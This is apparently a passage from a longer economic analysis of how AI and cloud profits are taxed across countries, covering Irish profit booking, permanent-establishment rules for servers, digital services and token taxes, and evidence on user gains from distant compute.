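Microsoft's *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information* for the year to June 2025 lists $47.1 billion of profit and 6,654 employees in Ireland, or $7.1 million per employee. Germany had $0.66 billion of profit and 3,471 employees, or about $190,000 per employee. The Irish total is close to the combined pre-tax profit of the sales and rights companies, so it can't double-count the holding company's dividends.

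In *Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, Microsoft lawyer Bullwinkel replies that single figures can mislead and that the company's tax structure reflects the location of its people, investments, functions, assets and risks. Irish staff do handle sales to several continents, which makes their profit per head look high. That could help explain the sales company's $5.2 billion, but hardly the rights company's $41 billion.

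Apple booked $34 billion of profit in Ireland in its 2025 financial year and had 5,575 staff there, according to The Irish Times' *Apple’s Irish operation accounted for two-fifths of $43bn global tax payments* (2026). That is about $6.1 million per employee. Setser and Weilandt describe Apple's roughly $80 billion of foreign profit as mostly Irish, but this seems overstated because $34 billion is well under half. Apple also paid Ireland $17.1 billion in tax that year, though much of this was back tax from a European state-aid case, according to PPC Land. The $5 billion it paid the following year, reported in Democracy Challenged's *Apple’s accounts now show what it pays Ireland* (2026), is a better guide to its usual tax payments.

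These profits explain much of the gap between Ireland's GDP and its national income. When a Japanese customer pays Microsoft's Irish sales company, the profit on the sale adds to Ireland's GDP but not to its gross national income (GNI). Setser and Weilandt note that Ireland lets companies deduct the cost of intellectual property they buy from their own group, so some of the income never shows up as profit. That income is still counted in GNI and is excluded only from modified GNI.

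The gap between Ireland's GDP and its modified GNI was €268 billion in 2025, close to the $300 billion (about €265 billion). The match is partly coincidental, because the gap also includes depreciation and excludes the tax on the profits, which Ireland keeps.

Ireland collected €32.9 billion of corporation tax in 2025, about a tenth of modified GNI. This gain depends on where companies hold their intellectual property rights. Microsoft's latest annual tax payment to Ireland, $6.5 billion, equals about a sixth of the 2025 total. If Microsoft moved its rights to the United States, as Alphabet did, Ireland could lose most of that payment even if all of Microsoft's servers stayed in the country.

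### Do the data centres explain any of it?

Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, but they appear to earn little of Microsoft's Irish profit. About $41 billion of that profit is in the rights company, whose income comes from royalties. Even if the sales company's whole $5.2 billion came from Irish servers, that would be 11% of the Irish total.

Microsoft's annual report shows a similar pattern. Microsoft's Irish operations earned about 30% of its worldwide pre-tax income in the year to June 2026. Ireland held less than 10% of its property, equipment and other long-lived assets, since the company lists every country above that level and the United States is the only one listed.

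Microsoft doesn't book large profits in the other European countries that host its data centres. It recorded $312 million of profit in the Netherlands and $78 million in Austria, including its sales offices. Microsoft classes its data-centre subsidiaries in both countries as administrative, management or support services, which fits the small margin in the $100 example.

Google also has data centres in Dublin, but Alphabet holds its intellectual property in the United States, and Setser and Weilandt report that the US government gets most of Alphabet's tax.

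These accounts show where Microsoft records profit, which may not be where the assets that earned it are. While AI chips are scarce, some cloud profit probably comes simply from having the machines, and a licence fee can move that profit to another country too. A host country's tax revenue, though, usually depends on the profit recorded there.

### Low US tax bills

The companies building most of the data centres also pay little US tax at the moment. FACT Coalition's *Ireland, AI and Microsoft’s Vanishing Tax Bill* reports that their current federal tax, meaning the tax due for the year itself, was 8.0% of US income for Google, 3.5% for Meta, 2.5% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the normal rate of 21%.

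Microsoft's annual report supports the figure for Microsoft, showing $2.5 billion of current federal tax on $103.6 billion of US income in the year to June 2026, or 2.4%. *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner, 2026) gets a slightly higher rate by first subtracting state taxes from the income.

Most of the gap comes from deferring tax. US law lets a company deduct the full cost of a server in the year it buys it instead of over the server's life. For a server that costs $100, the company saves $21 of tax at once and gives up later deductions. Compared with deducting $20 a year for five years, the gain is worth about $2.25 at 6% interest. The deferral works like an interest-free loan from the government, and as long as investment keeps growing, new loans more than replace the old ones.

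Microsoft recorded $12.8 billion of deferred federal tax on top of the $2.5 billion, which brought its rate to 14.7%. Deferral thus accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between its rate without deferred tax and 21%. Research credits and other deductions explain much of the rest.

Profit shifting lowers tax on income recorded abroad, so it can't explain a low rate on income that Microsoft records in the United States. Ireland's lower rate saved Microsoft $4.3 billion on its foreign profits, according to its annual report, or about $3.5 billion after other Irish tax effects, which is the figure FACT Coalition uses. The $103.6 billion excludes any profit already shifted out of the United States.

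In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid more cash tax to Ireland ($6.5 billion) than to the US federal government ($6.2 billion). This widely noticed comparison is misleading as evidence of increased profit shifting, because the US bill fell mainly as a result of write-offs on Microsoft's large equipment purchases. Its current federal tax fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year, while Ireland's share of its foreign income stayed at 81%. FACT Coalition worries about the next stage, when the write-offs slow down and profits from AI services, which are easy to shift, begin to arrive.

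### What carries over to AI

No dataset separates these companies' AI profits from the rest of their earnings, let alone by country. The evidence comes from the same companies and concerns the same kind of asset, since the rights to a trained model can move between subsidiaries just as the rights to Windows can.

AI costs much more to run than older software. Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and it had no overall operating profit to shift. Applying Microsoft's Irish margins to AI would therefore overstate how much profit the labs can shift today. Chip owners already make large profits, as shown in the margins by layer, and a host government may find these easier to tax because they depend on physical machines.

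In the rack example, if the owner pays its local data-centre company only its costs plus 5%, that company's profit is about $66,000 a year. A 15% tax on that profit raises $10,000, compared with $0.8 million on the owner's full profit at the lowest quoted rent.

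## Tax rules: which country can tax the profit from a server

A host government that wants more than $10,000 a year in tax from a $4.5 million rack can claim that the foreign parent pays its local data-centre company too little. It can also claim that the parent does business in the country through its servers and so owes tax there.

Tax treaties limit any claim on the parent. Most follow the OECD's Model Tax Convention, a template for two-country treaties, or a similar United Nations model. Under both, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office or a branch. The OECD model lets the country tax only the profit that belongs to that establishment. In treaties that adopt the United Nations model's wider rule, the country can also tax profit from similar business that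 the company does there by other means.

### When a server is a permanent establishment

Under the OECD's guidance, a server can be a permanent establishment because it is a machine in a particular place, but a website can't because it is only software and data. HMRC's *INTM264700*, a page of the UK tax authority's manual, explains that the main condition is that the company has the server at its own disposal, meaning it owns or leases the server and also operates it. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, nobody needs to work at the site, as long as the company controls the server and keeps it in one place for long enough.

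Companies that rent cloud capacity rarely meet this condition. A lab that sends its work to a hyperscaler's shared machines controls none of them. International Tax Review's *Cloud computing and international tax issues* quotes older OECD guidance under which a company can even pick a particular server in a particular place to host its website and still have no place of business there.

The server also has to do more than preparatory or auxiliary work, so a machine that only holds backup copies usually doesn't count. The OECD's test, reproduced in a United Nations (2019) paper, is whether the work at the site is an "essential and significant part" of the company's whole business. Work that uses a large share of the company's assets or staff is unlikely to be auxiliary.

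Inference should pass this test easily, because it is what an AI lab sells. Training is harder to classify. It could count as preparatory because it comes before the sale, and the guidance treats the courses a construction company gives workers before sending them abroad this way. But a large training site can hold a big share of a lab's assets, which would make it hard to call a side activity.

Unlike the OECD, the UK holds that a server can't by itself be the permanent establishment of a company that trades through a website on it, whether the company owns or rents the machine. The same setup could therefore give a company a taxable presence in the Netherlands but not in Britain. The OECD updated its Model Convention in November 2025, but the main changes described in KPMG's *OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) concern matters such as remote work and natural resources, not servers.

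Labs may become more likely to have permanent establishments as they buy their own hardware. If Anthropic put some of the chips it has begun to buy in a foreign data centre, in space reserved for its use, Loyens & Loeff's criteria would point towards a permanent establishment there. A lab can avoid the question by having a local subsidiary own and run the chips. The subsidiary then pays local tax on its own profit, and the dispute is again about the price that the parent pays it.

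Privacy and security laws can also cause a company to have a permanent establishment. *Data Localization as Tax Nexus* (Bowler Smith and Le, 2026) covers the rules in Vietnam, Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Vietnam, for example, can ask foreign online services to store user data in the country and open a local office, according to Lee of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank. Bowler Smith and Le argue that an AI company that responds by setting up dedicated inference machines under its own control can have a permanent establishment, even with no staff on site. They propose a test of control and co-location to separate such companies from those that only use a local host to comply with the law. Their study is a legal analysis of what a tax office could argue, not of what courts have accepted.

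### How much profit the host can tax

Tax officials treat a company's permanent establishment as if it were a separate business. They assign it the profit that such a business would earn for the work it does, the assets it uses and the risks it takes.

Bowler Smith and Le apply this approach to AI. The local servers host the model and direct requests to it, which earns a routine return, such as a small mark-up on cost. The residual profit left after routine returns goes to the offshore teams that develop the model and prepare its data. Under an OECD-style treaty, a country that successfully argues that a permanent establishment exists may therefore collect little more tax than it would from an ordinary hosting subsidiary.

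That division makes sense for the profit on the model, since nobody at the data centre built it, but it is more debatable for the profit on the chips. Unlike the foreign rights to Windows, AI chips have published rental prices, which makes the arm's-length principle easier to apply. A tax office could argue that no independent owner would rent out a rack at cost plus 5% when customers pay at least $6.6 million a year for one.

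The company can reply that the parent promises to pay the local business whether or not anyone uses the chips, and that an independent firm that took no risk would accept a small, steady margin. This is a good answer if the parent really does bear the risk. A host country that insisted on market prices would collect far more tax during a shortage, but none if rents fell below the rack's costs of about $1.3 million a year.

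A host government can avoid the argument over profit by taxing the equipment instead. In the rack example, the Virginia-style tax on computers raised about $75,000 a year regardless of how the owner divided its profit.

### One AI company, three taxes

Suppose a foreign AI company sells 400 a year to customers in a country and spends 100 a year running a data centre there through a subsidiary. The customers pay the company's sales office abroad. The country's government could tax the subsidiary's profit. It could also charge a digital services tax on the company's revenue from local users, or a withholding tax, which customers deduct from their payments abroad and send to the tax office.

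| Tax | Calculation | Revenue | Who may bear it | How the company may respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax on hosting | 100 × 8% mark-up × 15% | 1.2 | Mostly the company | Lower the mark-up, ask for a tax holiday or move the servers |
| Digital services tax | 400 × 3% | 12 | Customers, if prices rise; otherwise the company | Add a surcharge or ask its home government to retaliate |
| Withholding tax | 400 × 10% | 40 | Customers, the company or its home government | Make customers cover the tax or route payments through a treaty country |

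If the company moved its servers to a neighbouring country, the government would lose the 1.2 but could still collect the 12 or the 40.

The taxes that raise the larger sums have drawbacks because they are charged on sales. Suppose the company makes a profit of 100 on its 400 of sales. A 15% tax on all of that profit would raise 15, which is close to what the digital services tax would raise, but the withholding tax would take 40% of the profit. If the profit were 20, the withholding tax would be twice the profit. A lab that loses money, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026, would still owe the tax.

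A country gains only from the part of a tax that foreigners bear. If local customers pay all of a tax of 12 through higher prices, the country gains nothing overall, because the 12 its government collects comes from its own residents.

The evidence suggests that customers pay much of it. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), cites a French estimate, made before France introduced its tax, that 55% of the burden would fall on consumers, 40% on businesses that use the platforms and 5% on the large internet companies. On those figures, the company would bear 0.6 of the 12, half of what the profit tax on hosting raises.

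Google's behaviour fits this. It adds 2% to advertising bills in Britain and 5% in Austria, the same as each country's tax rate. Hebous and colleagues also found that countries imported fewer digital services, relative to other services, after they introduced such taxes. Higher prices would cause this, though the researchers note that the finding doesn't establish who pays.

These results come mainly from online advertising and marketplaces. The more easily an AI lab's customers can switch to a cheap open-weight model, the harder it would be for the lab to raise prices.

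Contracts often decide who bears a withholding tax. If the customer has promised that the company will receive its full 400, the customer must pay 444, of which 44 goes to the tax office. The company's home government may instead bear the cost by giving the company a credit for the foreign tax, but such credits have limits. Private customers can't easily withhold tax, so Uruguay makes financial intermediaries do it for audiovisual services.

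Treaties often rule out the withholding tax. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), all from the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, argue in *No Need to Reboot* that a customer who pays for inference is buying a service, because the customer never receives the model or any rights in it. Under an OECD-style treaty, the payment is then business profit, which the customer's country can't tax unless the provider has a permanent establishment there. Some governments argue that such payments are royalties for know-how, which many treaties let them tax. Plowgian and colleagues call this unfounded, but Australia's tax office has said it is exploring withholding tax on cloud services.

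The answer could change if a local cloud company runs its own copy of a foreign model for its customers. Its payments to the model's owner look more like royalties, although Plowgian and colleagues think the treaty treatment depends on the details. Treaties generally treat a royalty as arising in the country where the payer is resident. A country with a local cloud company could therefore gain a right to tax that it would not get from a foreign-owned server.

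Article 12B of the United Nations model treaty also lets the customer's country tax payments for automated digital services, even if the provider has no permanent establishment there. It applies only if the two countries have included it in their treaty.

### Digital services taxes under trade pressure

Digital services taxes avoid this problem because governments design them to fall outside tax treaties. But most of them wouldn't reach the 400 of AI sales, since they usually cover online advertising and marketplaces. They also apply only to very large groups. Britain's 2% tax applies to groups with at least £500 million of worldwide revenue from the services it covers and more than £25 million from British users. In its first year, 18 groups paid it, and five of them paid about 90% of the total. Digital services taxes raise less than 0.1% of all tax revenue in most countries that have them.

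Several governments introduced digital services taxes as a stopgap while the OECD negotiated a plan to give customers' countries a share of the largest multinationals' profits. That plan has stalled. Hebous and colleagues note that it would have covered fewer than 100 groups and less than 2% of global profits.

The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. Wossnig recounts that it investigated such taxes in at least six countries between 2019 and 2021, and prepared 25% tariffs that it then suspended. In early 2025, a presidential memorandum called for new investigations. Canada has since repealed its tax, and India ended the last of its two levies in April 2025. Recent US trade agreements commit partner countries not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies.

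Some countries have kept their taxes despite this pressure. In July 2026, Hebous and colleagues reported that Google still listed surcharges for Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. A smaller country that extended such a tax to AI would have to weigh modest revenue, much of it paid by its own residents, against tariffs on its exports.

### The minimum tax and tax holidays

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a company pays less somewhere, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent's home country can collect it, or failing that, other countries where the group operates.

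In January 2026, the countries in the agreement exempted US-headquartered groups from top-up taxes on profits earned outside the taxing country, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. US groups still have to pay a host country's domestic top-up tax, so a host that has one can still collect 15% from an American hyperscaler's local subsidiary.

The exemption makes tax holidays more attractive to US companies. Before it, if a host country charged no tax, another government could collect the 15%, so the host gave up revenue without helping the investor much. Now a host without a domestic top-up tax can offer a US group a low rate, and the group may keep the benefit, minus whatever it owes under US rules. Poorer countries competing for data centres may feel pressure to offer such rates.

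For a routine hosting subsidiary, though, the minimum tax may raise nothing. It exempts profit equal to a percentage of payroll and of the value of buildings and equipment, and in the long run that percentage is at least 5%. A rack that costs $4.5 million and loses its value evenly is worth $2.25 million on average, so at least $112,000 of profit a year is exempt. At cost plus 5%, the local company that owns the rack makes only $66,000. The minimum tax matters much more in countries like Ireland, where companies record the profit from their intellectual property.

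India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers around the world from Indian data centres. The companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profit India taxes as usual. If the Indian data-centre company belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the tax office accepts a profit of 15% on its costs.

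In the example above, that would mean a profit of 15 on costs of 100. At India's corporate tax rate of about 25%, India would collect 3.8, about three times the 1.2. In exchange, India gives up any claim on the foreign company's own profit. The attribution rules would probably have kept that claim small, and it could have taken years to settle in court. The holiday could cost India more if countries later agree to give hosts a larger share of the profit, because India has promised not to collect it for two decades.

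### A simulation of the tax on AI's rent

Wossnig's simulation compares taxes in a country, such as Britain, that uses AI owned abroad. The foreign owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of the country's output, and takes it abroad as a tax-deductible licence fee. The table shows the results once the economy is largely automated.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
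|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI, all servers at home | 0.0 | 69% |
| No tax on AI, four-fifths of servers abroad | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Foreign ownership rises in the simulation because the AI owner uses its rent to buy local companies. Taxes on the rent leave the owner less to spend. If the owner instead takes all the rent home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, so Wossnig treats the 69% as the top of a range.

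The ranking of the taxes follows largely from the assumptions. Wossnig assumes that the rent is a deductible fee, so corporate tax misses it, and that competition has removed the profit on hardware, so the location of the servers doesn't matter. The second assumption doesn't fit recent rental prices.

The 10% levy also taxes much more than rent. To raise 3.7% of output, it must apply to 37% of output, but rent is only 13% of output, so roughly two-thirds of the revenue comes from other income that AI generates. The withholding tax falls only on the rent, but its 30% rate is well above what treaties usually allow. At 10%, it would raise about 1.3% of output.

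Wossnig also tested some ways the owner might respond. If it can book more of the rent in a low-tax country, revenue from a package of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. If it supplies less AI when the tax goes up, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. But Wossnig didn't allow for the owner raising its markup, which is how Google responded to digital services taxes. If the owner did, residents would bear part of the tax and the levies would look less useful.

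The size of the rent is a guess about the future. Thirteen per cent of British output is around $500 billion a year, more than four times the combined worldwide revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised from the third quarter. Wossnig also finds that if competition from open-weight models eliminates the rent, no rent would be left to tax.

Wossnig concludes that compute and token taxes largely miss the rent, but did not simulate either tax. Wossnig instead argues against token taxes on the grounds that a token is a unit of accounting, not of value, and that AI companies can change how they count tokens.

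### The case for token taxes

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that governments add a percentage tax to the price of the tokens a customer buys. The customer's country would receive the money wherever the servers were, so countries without AI companies or data centres could also collect revenue. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax due.

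This tax differs from the fixed charge per token that the US investor Mark Cuban has suggested. The writer Dave Friedman objects to fixed charges because token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year, so any fixed rate soon becomes either too heavy to bear or too small to matter. A percentage tax rises and falls with the price. In practice, the proposal is close to the levy on AI revenue that Wossnig favours.

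A percentage tax should also be easier to enforce than Irwin and colleagues suggest, because if the tax is a share of the bill, the tax office mainly needs the invoices, as it does for value-added tax (VAT). They propose that auditors check token counts from outside the model, fall back on a standard charge for each type of model, and inspect the model itself if both fail. They concede that the first two methods don't work yet.

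Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) in proposing to charge a token tax only to final consumers. Taxing the AI that businesses use as an input would discourage them from using it to produce more. But a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would owe no token tax, even though lost revenue from wage taxes is one of the main reasons for the tax.

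A 10% tax on what consumers pay for chatbots would raise little at today's prices. Consumers worldwide paid the main chatbot companies about $14.2 billion in 2025, so it would have raised about $1.4 billion for all governments together. Irwin and colleagues suggest waiting until AI has transformed the economy, partly to avoid slowing its adoption.

Hebous and colleagues prefer to make VAT work properly on imported digital services. VAT already refunds the tax businesses pay on their inputs, and many countries already require foreign suppliers to register and pay. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue more generally against special taxes on AI, since people end up bearing the burden. VAT has the same limit as a way to share AI's gains. A government can collect it when its residents use AI, but consumers bear most of the tax and the foreign owner bears little.

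A token tax would also miss companies that run an open-weight model on their own chips, because they would have no cloud company to report their tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. A government could inspect chips on its own soil, so having the machines at home would help it tax these companies.

The United States could block token taxes with the same tariff threats it has used against digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues propose that countries counter this by acting in groups, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws. That is plausible for the EU but would do little to help a small country outside any such group.

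A tax on the calculations that chips perform would be easier to audit. But if engineers halve the number of calculations needed for an answer, the tax halves too, although the answer is worth as much as before. And if the host country charged it at the data centre, companies could avoid it by serving the same customers from another country.

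## Evidence from users: gains without local compute

A country can tax only a small part of what a foreign AI company earns, but its residents gain directly whenever the AI is worth more to them than it costs. In the Nairobi clinics, the model cost 4 US cents per patient, and the fall in antibiotic spending, if real, saved 15 cents. Kenya would then be 11 cents better off per patient, even if every server was abroad.

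Moving the servers to Kenya would add little to that. By the rough split in the supply-chain accounts, about 3 cents of each dollar that Anthropic's customers pay go to electricity and other running costs, and 7 cents go to the site and the equipment around the servers. If OpenAI's costs are similar, hosting would bring Kenya between 0.1 and 0.4 cents a patient, before subtracting the cost of generating the power. Local servers would matter much more if they made the tool better or let more clinics use it. A 4% increase in the clinics' gain would be worth as much as all the hosting income.

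### What firms gained from the cloud

Cloud computing has a longer record than AI. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, studies 8,251 British firms with data for 2008, 2013 and 2015. Firms that buy cloud services may have been growing faster anyway, so the paper uses the spread of fibre broadband as an instrument for cloud adoption. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers fitted fibre equipment to about 30% of Britain's telephone exchanges. Fibre speeds fall from about 80 to 17 megabits a second over the first two kilometres of cable, so two similar firms could get very different speeds depending on their distance from an exchange built decades earlier.

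Among firms that were at most ten years old in 2008, adopting the cloud raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9%. Older firms did not grow, though their sales per worker rose a little. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so a 14% rise is two or three people, which makes the large effects on young firms more plausible. These effects apply only to firms that bought cloud services because fibre arrived, and these firms may have gained more than others would.

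The distance that mattered was the distance to the telephone exchange. Each extra kilometre cut a firm's chance of adopting the cloud by about 3 percentage points, and firms more than a kilometre away showed no significant change in employment after fibre arrived.

DeStefano and colleagues did not measure firms' distance from the data centres they used, but the dates of the study indicate where some of the servers were. Amazon and Microsoft opened their first British cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve an area) in late 2016, and Google followed in 2017. British firms that bought from these companies during the study period were therefore using servers in Ireland or on the continent. The result shows that young firms could gain a lot before the largest providers opened data centres in Britain. It doesn't prove that foreign servers were just as good, because other firms bought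 from smaller British hosts.

Caldarola and Fontanelli (2024), in *Scaling up to the cloud*, studied French firms with at least ten employees and used lightning as their instrument. Lightning causes network failures and makes equipment more expensive to maintain, so firms in lightning-prone areas were less likely to have fast broadband or buy cloud services. Cloud users' sales grew about 6% more over five years, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The gain was about 4 percentage points smaller for a firm with ten times the sales.

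Small firms had this advantage only when they rented software, such as accounting or customer-management programs, and not when they rented storage or processing power. The parts of France with more lightning may differ from the rest in other ways, though the study compares firms within the same region and industry. Two of its three survey years, 2015 and 2017, fall before Amazon and Microsoft had Paris regions in full operation.

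Studies of whole industries find more limited gains. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, found a positive link between cloud adoption and labour productivity only in manufacturing. This may be partly because firms need time to learn. Brand, Demirer and colleagues, in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, tracked how fully nearly 100,000 firms used the processors they rented, and found efficiency rose by 33% in the first year. The customers' own engineers made that improvement, wherever the processors were.

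None of these studies compares firms before and after a cloud company opened the first region in their country, which would be a direct test.

### How much delay distance adds

A request takes a tenth of a second to cross 10,000 kilometres of cable and back, a delay that matters far more for some uses of AI than for others. The table compares it with the delay three of these uses can tolerate.

| Use | Acceptable delay | Delay from 10,000 km of cable |
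|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Several seconds for a full answer | 0.1 seconds, there and back |
| Live speech | 0.15 seconds one way with little effect on the conversation; 0.4 seconds at most | 0.05 seconds one way |
| Control of fast machinery | 0.0005 to 0.002 seconds for a full cycle | 0.1 seconds, there and back |

The speech limits come from the International Telecommunication Union's planning guidance for telephone calls, and the machinery limits come from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks.

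Even a software agent that calls a distant model 200 times waits only 20 extra seconds, which is negligible in an hour-long task.

Distance matters more for speech. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that the model took 0.32 seconds on average to answer speech, so a distant server would make the pause about a third longer. People would probably notice, but most of the pause would still come from the model.

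Fast machinery can't use a distant server. Even if computation took no time, the cable could be at most 200 kilometres long for a 0.002-second control cycle and 50 kilometres for a 0.0005-second one. The controller has to be in or near the factory, and a national data centre in the capital would be too far from most of a large country.

Real connections are slower than these figures because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The World Bank warns that AI services get slower and worse as the distance to the data centre grows, and that live speech recognition and robot control are affected most. Cloud companies have responded by building small "edge" sites closer to customers. *Measuring Latency Reduction and the Digital Divide of Cloud Edge Datacenters* (2023) compares the locations of these sites with census data and night-time lights, and finds that access to them is unequal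 along economic lines. Poorer users may therefore wait longer, but a slow mobile connection to the nearest mast would delay them wherever the server was.

### Where people use AI and where the chips are

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the quarter. The estimates are based on anonymous data from Microsoft's software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The table lists some of the results alongside what is known about compute in each country.

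| Country | Share using AI, early 2026 | Compute in the country |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | Large AI sites, with more under construction |
| Norway | 48.6% | Not among Europe's five main hosts |
| Spain | 44.2% | Not among Europe's five main hosts |
| Hungary | 32.2% | No Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud region by 2025 |
| United States | 31.3% | 175 of the world's top 500 supercomputers, with about half of their total capacity |
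| Germany | 31.1% | One of Europe's five main hosts, with 41 of the world's top 500 supercomputers |
| Italy | 30.2% | One of Europe's five main hosts |

The five main hosts are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, the countries that the World Bank singles out for substantial computing power.

Hungary is the clearest case of high use with little compute, with its people using AI slightly more than Americans do. The United States is the clearest case of the reverse, ranking 21st in use. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands, which rank second, fourth and ninth in use, all temporarily paused building new data centres to protect their grids. But all three already had many data centres, so they show only that use can grow while building stops. The UAE has both high use and large AI sites, so it does not help show whether use depends on local compute.

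According to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*, Microsoft similarly stressed in its 2025 report that countries can adopt AI quickly without data centres or leading AI labs. Microsoft sells cloud services across borders and has an interest in this conclusion, but its data for rich countries support it.

Poor countries are harder to judge because they lack much else that users need besides compute. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, so the North's rate was 79% higher. Internet access was 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South, which means there were about 31 AI users per 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South. Measured this way, the North's lead is about 30%, so the difference in internet access accounts for more than half of the original gap. Adjusting for digital skills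 as well reduces the lead to about 23%. The calculation is rough because Microsoft counts only working-age users and the internet figures cover everybody. But after these two adjustments, little of the gap is left for a shortage of local chips to explain, and income differences would account for some of that.

AI use rises with income in every dataset. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's estimates, reports a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. Anthropic found the same pattern for its chatbot Claude in September 2025. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict and Canada's was 2.9 times, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. India still ranked second in total use, behind the United States, in Anthropic's January 2026 report.

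Since rich countries also build more data centres, a simple correlation between compute and use would say little about whether one causes the other.

Changes over time are more informative. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, to 30.7%. Microsoft links that rise to GPT-5, which handles Korean much better than earlier models. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on Microsoft's latest figures, puts the share at 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft also credits better models for growth in AI use in Japan, as scores on professional exams in Japanese rose from about 51% to more than 90% over successive models. A better model reaches every country at once, without any change in where the chips are. But South Korea was also investing in data centres at the time, so the timing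 alone doesn't show the cause.

In all its figures, Microsoft counts a person who tried a chatbot the same as a programmer who uses one all day. It also estimates phone use largely from data on its own platforms, which is risky in countries where most people have only a phone. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), countries with too little data receive a regional average, and coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is thin. The figures are therefore weakest for the countries where the case for local compute is most contested.

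### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

The most encouraging trial of whether people in a poor country gain from distant AI comes from Sierra Leone. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than pupils there typically learn in a year, and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

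The model almost certainly ran abroad. Google has no data centre in Sierra Leone, and the closest cloud region it had opened by 2025 is in Madrid, about 3,700 kilometres from Freetown. Cable transmission over that distance adds roughly 0.04 seconds to each answer, too little for pupils to notice.

Google tested its own product, and its eight-week test was too short to show whether the gains last. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may widen gaps within a class. The lessons also needed teachers, devices and a working connection, which many rural schools in the region don't have. For these reasons, the result might not hold across the whole country, but putting the servers in Freetown wouldn't solve any of these problems.

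### How much of the value users keep

Users in a country that owns no part of the AI industry gain only the value that the owners don't capture. For most past innovations, users received nearly all of the value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus reasoned that an innovator who finds a cheaper way to make something can hold the price up and keep part of the saving until rivals catch up. The innovator's total gain then depends on the share it keeps at first and how fast that share shrinks. To estimate the initial share, Nordhaus examined how prices and profits in US business moved when productivity rose. Most of the savings went into lower prices rather than higher profits. Nordhaus estimated the initial share at about 7% and judged that it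 shrinks by around 20% a year.

With those numbers, an innovation that saves $100 a year earns its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 a year after ten years, while buyers keep the rest.

The 2.2% is an average over the whole economy, including many ideas that nobody could protect. A company with a patent or a captive market can keep far more, and Nvidia's operating margin of 67% suggests that chip designers now do. Nordhaus's buyers and sellers were mostly in one country, so the estimate measures how much passes to buyers but not what happens when all the sellers are foreign. If 2.2% is anywhere near right for AI in the long run, a country of users gives up very little by owning none of it.

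Survey evidence on chatbots also suggests that users receive most of the value, though estimates of their share vary widely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the US consumer surplus at $172 billion, which is 92% of the total when added to the $14.2 billion that the main chatbot companies collected from consumers worldwide. The share falls to 53% if the surplus is based on the median user's answer instead of the mean. Both shares are minimums because they count all of the worldwide revenue, and Americans paid only part of it.

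These surveys asked only Americans, so we can't assume their dollar figures apply to Kenya or Hungary. Fan and Nguyen cover 86 countries, but they value each hour saved at local wages. An hour saved for a nurse who earns $30 an hour counts 15 times as much as an hour saved for a nurse who earns $2, though the second nurse may have more patients waiting. Fan and Nguyen's figures estimate money saved reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to which country's people are better off.

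### Cheaper answers and models to download

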